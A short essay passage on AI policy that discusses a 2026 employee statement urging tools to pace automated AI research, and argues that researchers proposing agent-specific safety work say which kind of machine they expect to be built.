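Governments could also prepare ways to slow AI development before they know whether they will need them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement names a particular activity and doesn't mention superintelligence. The tools would be useful if research accelerated dangerously at any level of AI ability, although a government might also be tempted to use them against a foreign rival. Brundage similarly thought that governing AI more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever came.

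Other work, such as proofs about reward-maximising agents, depends on a particular kind of machine. So does a plan for giving a machine permanent values, which matters mainly if people won't be able to correct it afterwards. Applicants who propose such work should have to say which kind of machine they have in mind and why they expect it to be built.
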